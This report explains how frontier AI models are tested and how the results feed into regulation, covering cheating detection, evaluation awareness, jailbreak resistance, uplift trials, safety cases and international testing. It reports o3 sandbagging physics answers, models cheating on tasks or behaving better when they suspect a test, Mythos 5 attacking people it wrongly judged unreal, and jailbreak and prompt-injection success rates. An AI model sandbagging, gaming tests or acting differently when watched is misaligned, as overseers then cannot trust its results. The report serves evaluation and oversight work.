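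The American centre, CAISI, tried to limit missed cases by starting with "overzealous" scanners and then removing false alarms. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that three language models each read the transcript, the score and the intended solution, then rated their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases that averaged at least 5, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating that it reported. AISI estimated how much its scanner missed by running it on cheating that people had already found, though such cases may also be easier for a scanner to find.

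Someone still has to evaluate the scanner, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps. They also reject the objection that the money would be better spent on more runs, because they think an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely. For example, more runs of τ-Bench Airline would have given a more precise measurement of the wrong score.

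### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Small details can reveal a test. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", and the researchers discovered this only later.

A model's awareness that it is being tested usually does little to distort a capability test, because a model that recognises a chemistry exam still has to know the chemistry. The exception is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because too good a result would count against it.

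Awareness of being tested is a bigger problem in a propensity test, which measures how a model tends to behave. An agent that can tamper with a safety check may leave it alone because it suspects that someone is watching. Holding back takes no extra skill, and the result would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves in real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore measured separately whether models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell tests from real use.

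In the latest figures, from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Testers therefore cannot assume that the model took their scenarios for real work. They also cannot easily compare how it behaves with and without that suspicion, since only about eight in 200 runs would be without it.

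The 96% is the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, including any in which it wasn't sure of it or behaved no differently. To interpret the figure, we also need to know how often the model raises the same possibility in real use. If it did so in 90% of real tasks, it would be bad at telling tests from real use, but if it did so in only 2%, it could easily behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

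Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but it measures something else. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during behavioural tests, and a judge scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company does not say whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

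*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what most people would fear. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false.

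An informal experiment on a newer model seems at first to differ from OpenAI's result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result may agree with OpenAI's. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. Either way, the effect varies between models, so evaluators cannot correct every score by the same amount.

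A model may be aware that it is being tested even if the transcript never mentions a test. Models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour, and some write no reasoning at all before certain actions. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, rarely wrote any reasoning before the actions that AISI classed as cheating. If fewer transcripts mention a test, the test may have become more realistic, or the model may be writing less. The Network describes measuring unspoken awareness as an open line of research.

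Signs that a model thought it was being tested do not excuse bad behaviour, however. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the British institute's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. A developer that dismisses a bad result because the model "knew it was a test" is relying on the model's judgement about what is real.

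Evaluators can make tests more realistic, and the AI Security Institute has built a tool for this that simulates real working environments. They can also compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests alongside monitoring during training and deployment. Outside evaluators rarely have records of real use, so they depend on the developer for the best check on their own results.

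### Are such results fit for regulation?

The objections to using test results in regulation are serious. Half the tasks in a well-known benchmark turned out to be faulty, and single grading errors changed other scores by a sixth. A company facing a penalty could reasonably ask what else is wrong with the test. Two companies might receive different scores because only one of their models followed the rules. In a test of behaviour, a model, unlike a bridge under a load test, may also behave differently because it is being tested.

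The usual reply is that all measurement has error, and that regulators can work with error if evaluators disclose it and put limits on it. Police speed cameras are not exact either, so the authorities allow a margin. The ministry's score shows how this could work. Suppose evaluators find in the logs that 6 of the model's 140 successes came from looking up the answer. Of its 60 failures, 20 were refusals and 8 came from mistakes in the answer key. Counting the 6 as failures gives 134 out of 200, or 67%. Counting them as successes, and assuming that the model could have solved all 28 disputed failures, gives 168, or 84%. Before allowing for chance, the score is therefore between 67% and 84%. That range is enough to establish that the model exceeds a threshold of 50%, but not whether it exceeds one of 75%.

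Refusals, impossible tasks and the use of a degraded copy of the model can hide a dangerous ability, but they cannot make a model appear to have one it lacks. A high score on a test with these faults is therefore still a warning, while a low score is only weak reassurance.

The reply is convincing for capability tests whose logs someone has checked. It is much weaker for tests of behaviour, because nobody yet knows how to limit the effect of a model's unspoken awareness of being tested. A regulator can use bad behaviour in such a test as a reason to investigate, but should not treat good behaviour as proof that a model is safe.

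### The minimum contents of a test report

A reader also needs to know how independent the work was. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) set a good example in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They state at the start that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

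Without the following information, a reader cannot judge a result and should not rely on it:

1. The claim that the test supports, and what it leaves out.
2. The exact model version, provider, dates, settings, tools, budget and safeguards, with the version of the test code.
3. The number of tasks and attempts, the score and its margin of error, and any runs left out, with reasons.
4. How many logs exist, how many people read and how many a scanner read. If the evaluator cannot publish the logs, it should say who may inspect them.
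5. The rules the model received, the cheating found, both attempted and successful, and how the evaluator scored it.
6. The number of refusals, faulty tasks and technical failures, with the score both including and excluding them.
7. How well the grader and any scanner agreed with people, on how large a sample, and how often each missed something or raised a false alarm.
8. What the evaluator did to check that it had a sound copy of the model.
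9. How often the model mentioned a test, how the evaluator looked for this, and any evidence that it changed the model's behaviour. For a test of behaviour, the report should also give a comparison with real use or say that none was possible.
10. Who paid, what access the evaluator had and what the developer refused, whether the developer could block or cut the report, and whether any cuts affect the conclusions.

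## From test results to a judgement about risk

Suppose the ministry's result passes all these checks, and the model really can find most security flaws in short pieces of code. Whether hospitals then suffer more break-ins also depends on who can use the model, whether its safeguards work, and how much it adds to what attackers could already do.

The same model capability can lead to different amounts of harm, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose 1,000 unskilled attackers try to break into hospital networks each year and 1% succeed, making 10 break-ins. If all of them used a model that doubled their success rate, there would be 10 more. If safeguards kept nine in ten of them from getting any help, there would be only one more. If a free, downloadable model already gave the same help, the new model would add none, even without safeguards. And if publicity about AI hacking led another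 1,000 people to try, there would be 10 more break-ins even with perfect safeguards.

### Comparison, bottleneck or simulation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers in this industry body use capability tests to assess risk. The quickest method is to compare a new model with one they have already judged acceptable.

Reflection, the developer of a model called Beam, ran a comparison of this kind with people playing the role of novice attackers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants used either Beam or Kimi K3, a model that was already available, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection scored the plans against 14 requirements for success in a laboratory. Fewer of the Beam plans scored above zero, and the best of them scored lower than the best Kimi plan. The trial was small, and nobody tried the plans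 in a laboratory. Even a large trial of this kind could show only that Beam adds little to what attackers can already do with Kimi K3, and both models might still be dangerous.

Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a large total increase. If each of ten successive models gives 10% more help than the one before, every step looks small, but the tenth gives about 2.6 times as much help as the original model. A fixed baseline prevents this. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI's framework measures a model's help with known biological threats against what people could do with the tools available in 2021.

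If a model is too capable for a comparison to be reassuring, developers can look for a bottleneck, a step that experts believe would defeat most attackers, and test whether the model removes it. OpenAI thinks hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks in biology. If the experts have picked the wrong step, the test will give false reassurance. The most direct method is to simulate a large part of the attack, which avoids having to pick a single step. Researchers give the model to some participants but not others and count how many in each group succeed.

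### How hard the safeguards are to get through

In a safeguard test, skilled people or automated attackers act as hostile users and look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Counting refusals is not enough, because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore also runs tests that a model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. The model's own refusals are one of several layers of protection.

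UK AISI measures how much expert work it takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems that came out six months apart. The institute's experts got past the first system's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours, and they had to develop a new jailbreak. They expect a novice to need far longer. Since they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, it is more useful to measure the effort an attack takes than to ask whether one is possible.

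The risk from a jailbreak also depends on the quality of the answers it produces, since an answer that gets past the filters may still be wrong. When outside testers find a jailbreak, OpenAI first checks how much forbidden material it gives access to, and then how much it reduces the model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria on both counts. The non-profit SecureBio ran a simpler test, in which Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. A report needs both figures, because a system that refused everything would score 100% on the first.

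Results for one system or subject are a poor guide to another. UK AISI often found safeguards much easier to get past in subjects other than biology, and basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems. It also found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Resistance seems to depend on how much work the developer has put into the safeguards.

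If a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work to find, only the first attacker has to do that work. If that person publishes the method, everyone else may need only minutes to use it until the developer closes the gap. A safeguard report should therefore also include how quickly the developer notices and fixes new jailbreaks.

### Whether the model helps its users

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift study in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and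 OpenAI with the safety filters off. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference was not quite significant. People with models also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

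Exam scores would have suggested a bigger effect. METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a novice using the model may not know which question to ask, or notice that an answer is wrong.

### What the trial could have detected

The result does not rule out that the models helped. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the study would have had 90% power to detect a gap that large.

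The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Outside forecasters also underestimated the difficulty. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 experts, and the predictions of 12% and 27% were far too high. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a real tripling.

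The confidence interval shows the same problem. The ratio between the two groups' success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five times as successful, but weak evidence against a doubling.

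It tells us even less about later models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the participants' chats and notebooks to re-examine a task that began with choosing materials and a method on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them completed the task. But many had also requested wrong materials and used them. Only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked.

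Among those 29, the success rate was 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56. The higher figure may overstate the novices' practical skills, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, bad advice from the models explains part of the poor result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A larger effect is therefore plausible with newer models, although nobody in the reanalysis tested one in a laboratory.

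Models already help a lot with work that people can do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. UK AISI found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure if they used a model. If 10% would have succeeded without a model, 4.7 times the odds means that about 34% would succeed with one, rather than 47%.

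UK AISI also reports that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This may be because more determined people both used the model more and worked harder at the tasks. In the Active Site trial, participants who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells.

No laboratory trial of 2026 models on the scale of Active Site's appears to be public yet. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Such delays are hard to avoid. Active Site finished its experiment in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A company or regulator deciding whether a model can go on sale will usually have laboratory results only for earlier models.

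### How thresholds trigger safeguards

Developers therefore rely mostly on faster tests and on thresholds set in advance. In a safety framework, a company defines a threshold by describing a capability, and commits to certain protections once a model has it. In December 2025 METR counted 12 companies with safety frameworks, and nine of the frameworks included capability thresholds.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A third-party summary, *CB Threat Models*, gives the definition of the lower one, CB-1. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. When it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had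 probably crossed CB-1, it applied these protections:

- filters that check conversations in real time, with controls on who can be exempt from them
- rewards for people who report weaknesses, and monitoring of threats
- security measures against theft of the model

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could create a new kind of danger, and the company must have safeguards while it is still developing the model.

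For biology, OpenAI compares a model's scores with those of human experts. It ran four tests of Astra at the High level:

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
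| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two thresholds if refusals count as failures and three if they count as successes. OpenAI uses the second method, which probably overstates the model's knowledge. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High, but says laboratory trials could change this conclusion.

A model reaches the Critical level in cyber security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached it.

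Astra's perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws was part of the evidence. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's experts then had it try to break into a browser and an operating system, both well protected, without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a copy of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. It also took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

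However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests of Astra. Whether two systems and some benchmarks amount to "many" systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. UK AISI's later Zero Energy result supports that reading.

In response to the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, encrypted the model's files, isolated it more strictly and monitored all its tool use. It also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to approved users. OpenAI's highest threshold imposes conditions on a release but does not forbid one, and the company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

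### Building a safety case

A threshold determines when a company needs strong safeguards, but not whether those safeguards are strong enough. To show that they are, the company can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases. For each threat, they describe how the harm could happen, which models are relevant, what protections exist and how large the remaining risk is. According to *Section 2* of the same third-party summary, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall assessments like these.

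If the developer of the ministry's model wanted to offer it to the public as a chatbot, the developer could build a short safety case in four steps.

1. **Claim.** For the next six months, the chatbot will not noticeably help unskilled people break into hospital networks. This names the users, the harm and the period. Nobody could test a claim that the model is simply "safe".
2. **Argument.** The developer breaks the claim into smaller statements that would together make it true.
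3. **Evidence.** It gives a reason to believe each statement.
4. **Doubts.** It lists what could make a statement false even if the evidence is accurate.

| Statement | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People can reach the model only through the chatbot | An outside review of the company's security | An insider could leak the model |
| The chatbot refuses nearly all requests for help with an attack | 300 test requests, none of which got through | Real attackers may be more skilled or patient than the testers |
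| The company stops people who keep trying | An exercise in which it had to find testers among ordinary users | A real attacker may be harder to recognise |

The second and third statements in the table partly back each other up, because if the model fails to refuse a harmful request, the company may still catch the user. Neither makes up for a failure of the first, because a stolen model is as hard to safeguard as an open-weight one. The developer should also say which events would end the case early, such as the publication of a new jailbreak.

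### Three hundred trials without a failure

The second statement is based on 300 successful refusals. If the chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true rate were above 1%, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. This makes 1% the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

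The bound for any number of trials *n* is the failure rate *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small failure rates, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A million comparable requests could therefore produce up to 10,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. The testers would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. A single failure in the original 300 trials would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

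The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 trials were 30 requests, each reworded ten times, the bound could be as high as 10%.

An even bigger problem arises if real users differ from the testers. Suppose one in 1,000 requests for help with an attack comes from a skilled attacker, who gets through half the time, while nobody else ever does. Even if the testers had drawn their 300 requests at random from real ones, there would be a 74% chance that none came from a skilled attacker. In a million requests, the safeguards would fail about 500 times. That is well below 10,000, but every failure would help the most dangerous users.

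If one of those attackers publishes the method and everyone else copies it, half of all requests will get through. That is 500,000 in a million, or 50 times the upper bound. The testers counted correctly and the formula is right, but the bound no longer holds because the users changed their behaviour.

The rule of three therefore works best for accidental failures, such as a chatbot occasionally misreading a question. It is a poor guide to the risk from attackers, who look for failures on purpose. The developer's second statement would be more convincing if experts had also spent a few weeks trying to break the safeguards.

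### Can a company argue its own case?

A company that writes a safety case usually wants to release the product. It can choose a claim that suits its evidence and list only the doubts it can answer. The test results leave plenty of room for such choices. Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's tests, so the conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low depended partly on judgement.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that a company's bare assurance has the same bias and is harder to check. A written argument lets a critic point to the weak statement. METR's review of part of an Anthropic risk report shows that outsiders can do this, though Anthropic could have vetoed it. The public version of a case may also contain too little detail to check. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards because the full version contains information that could help attackers.

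The reply is sound if someone outside the company sees the full case before release and has time to write the case against it. It would also help to agree, before testing starts, on the claim and on the results that would defeat it. Without these conditions, a safety case may do little more than present the company's own view in a favourable light.

Companies also write the thresholds meant to restrain them. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's higher biological threshold used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face it raises the bar, because a model could greatly speed up a moderately resourced team without being able to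 replace a world-leading specialist.

There are good reasons to let developers revise thresholds. They know their models best, and tests become less useful over time. OpenAI, for example, is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table because they may be saturated. Companies also do not always interpret their own rules in their favour. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached its highest cyber level, despite some disadvantage to itself. But one such decision is weak evidence of what a company will do when a rival is about to launch first.

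Outside rules now limit a little how freely companies can set and change their own risk thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. California requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds. Publication makes a change easier to notice, but the companies still choose the level. Anyone relying on a threshold should ask for any earlier wording, the date it changed, and whether any model the company was developing then would have crossed the old threshold.

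## Making results comparable between countries

A threshold means the same thing in London and Singapore only if institutes in both places would give the same model about the same score. Competent institutes often don't, mostly for mundane reasons:

- They may test different copies of the model, since some hosts run it with less precise arithmetic.
- One may put worked examples in the prompt, or tell the model to reason before it answers.
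- An agent may have different tools, or a tool that works on one network and fails on another.
- One may use human graders and the other a language model.
- They may ask the questions in different languages, and a translation can change what a question asks.

The Network's members have run three joint exercises to find out how much such differences matter, studying their own methods more than the models.

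| Exercise | Members taking part | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, with input from others | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | English, with one benchmark in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | All ten | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm; two cyber benchmarks | Ten |
| July 2025 | All except the US | Two unnamed models as agents; two more for cyber tasks | 156 tasks on data leaks and fraud; 119 hacking tasks | Nine |

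### One model, three scores

In the pilot, three teams ran the same open-weight model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. All three teams gave it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the US even used the same examples.

According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. Their programs had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

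On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately varied the prompts. The US team asked the model to reason, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got an F1 score of 82.7. Singapore and the UK used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. The American and British margins of error were only 0.3 and 0.4 points, and they accounted for chance but not for the choice of prompt. A reader who saw only the scores and margins might therefore conclude that the two countries had tested different models.

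The teams concluded that institutes should settle their methods before testing and report how scores vary across prompts. The US also ran a multilingual benchmark, on which the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may explain part of the gap.

### Ten languages

In the second exercise, Singapore ran prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks in all ten languages. Colleagues elsewhere translated prompts and reviewed the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English.

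Some gaps are much larger than the averages show. Japan ran its own test of prompt injection, in which text given to a model is meant to override its instructions. Against one model, the attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Attackers outside Japan can exploit this gap too, by using a translation program.

The choice of grader also made a big difference. Japanese reviewers rejected 81 of one model's answers to 400 prompts, while the language model acting as judge rejected only 41 of those 81, and no others. The same answers would therefore score about 80% with human graders and 90% with the automated one. Across the exercise, the judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The Japanese reviewers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it,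 so the true gap could be larger.

Human reviewers also disagreed with each other. A French reviewer thought one answer gave usable instructions for disabling copyright protection, while an English reviewer thought a similar answer was too vague to use. In South Korea, reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they reread an answer.

Some prompts changed meaning in translation. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it. The Canadian team could not treat a prompt about the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a test of illegal copying, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, testing the judge with different prompts and languages, and running each test more than once.

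The UK also ran Mistral Large on Cybench and a French cyber benchmark. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this time the members agreed on prompts at the start, which saved time reconciling the results. The Network warned against treating any of the results as a sign that a model was fit for release.

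### Agents, leaks and fraud

The third exercise had a similar purpose. Its main focus was improving testing methods, not ranking models, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as posting tweets from a file that included a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not do real damage.

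*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for a larger, closed model and 23% for a smaller, open one. These rates reflect ability to use tools as well as safety, because on some harmless tasks an agent that could not use the tools failed the safety test.

A model can also seem safer in a language because it is less capable in it. In the tasks on leaks, the smaller model did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspects that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it. Two countries that compare such pass rates may therefore be measuring differences in language skill as much as differences in safety.

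In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two language models acted as judges and disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were more lenient than the human reviewers in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so no single correction would work for every language.

### Agents and hacking

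The UK led the cyber work with Australia and the EU AI Office. They tested two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 tasks, making ten attempts at each task and changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. In one set of runs, the stronger model solved about 68% of Intercode and 10% of Cybench. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost no successes.

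These findings may not apply to newer models. Prompts had mattered a lot in the pilot, and UK AISI has since found that recent models do use larger budgets. As models change, institutes therefore need to recheck which settings matter.

Raising the temperature made one model perform worse and barely affected the other. Seah and colleagues name Model E as the sensitive one in their analysis but Model F in their key findings, so the label isn't reliable without checking the data. Their analysis suggests that the models responded differently because they had different limits on which words they could choose from, so their conditions differed even at the same temperature.

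A keyword search found signs of test environment faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An institute that had corrected the name would have reported a higher score for the same agent.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no later joint exercise published by the Network (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026), but Singapore and South Korea followed up on data leaks by themselves. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) covers 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, in which an agent might reveal information even though nobody is attacking it.

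### What the members agreed after San Diego

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement from its meeting in San Diego two months earlier. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out:

1. Evaluators should state what a test is for before they develop or run it.
2. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
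3. They should decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, and set up the test accordingly.
4. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
5. They should report each evaluation separately, including how they tried to draw out the model's abilities.
6. Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
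7. Results should come with estimates of uncertainty, and tests should reflect real conditions.
8. Evaluations should take account of different languages and cultures.

These principles are sensible but don't make scores comparable. Three teams could follow all eight and still report the pilot's reading scores of 73, 78 and 83 for the same model. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the consensus as preliminary and as covering automated evaluations.

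The members left open whether a test should start from a risk model, which is a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to harm. They also left open what evaluators should put first when resources are limited, how much evaluators should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems.

### What Seoul took up

By the Seoul meeting in July 2026, individual members had published answers to three of these questions, according to UK AISI. France wrote about priorities, Singapore about testing systems and Canada about sharing information. These are the members' own proposals, and the Network's joint guide on automated tests is the only new text that represents all ten members. Risk models and templates were not among the three topics, though Canada argues for flexible templates and refers to a post by the EU AI Office on the risks a test addresses. The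 members plan to work on agents next.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes adjusting the level of detail to the audience. The public should get an evaluation's purpose, method, settings and uncertainty, along with any conflicts of interest. Trusted governments and evaluation networks could receive more sensitive material, such as successful jailbreaks, under controls. Developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. If a dataset is too dangerous to release, evaluators can explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps publish invented examples.

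Canada also wants evaluators to keep a large share of their test items secret. An institute in another country would then need private access to those items to check a result, and the original institute would have to trust it not to reveal them. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

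### Methods, results and recognition

Countries can cooperate on testing to three degrees: they can share methods, share results, or recognise another country's test in place of their own.

Institutes already have shared methods in the joint guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, free toolkits and the lessons from the exercises. But the guide does not cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it, get the same score for a model and still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

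Members share some results. The Canadian news outlet The Logic reports that the UK and the US signed a deal to share information and develop evaluations together. The Network publishes findings from its joint exercises, but the later reports don't identify which model got which score, so a regulator could not use them to act against a particular product. The Network does not appear to have announced a standing arrangement for all ten members to exchange results on unreleased models.

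Recognition would mean, for example, that an Australian regulator accepted a British test instead of commissioning its own. It is not among the Network's published points of agreement or its plans after Seoul. It would probably require:

- proof that the tested version is the one on sale in the second country, and notice of later changes
- an agreed test and an agreed way of interpreting its score
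- regular checks of each institute's work by the others
- access to the logs, and testers who will explain the result if the company disputes it
- a law that lets the regulator rely on a foreign finding
- extra tests for local languages and laws
- a fallback if the testing country loses access to models, as Britain did in September 2026

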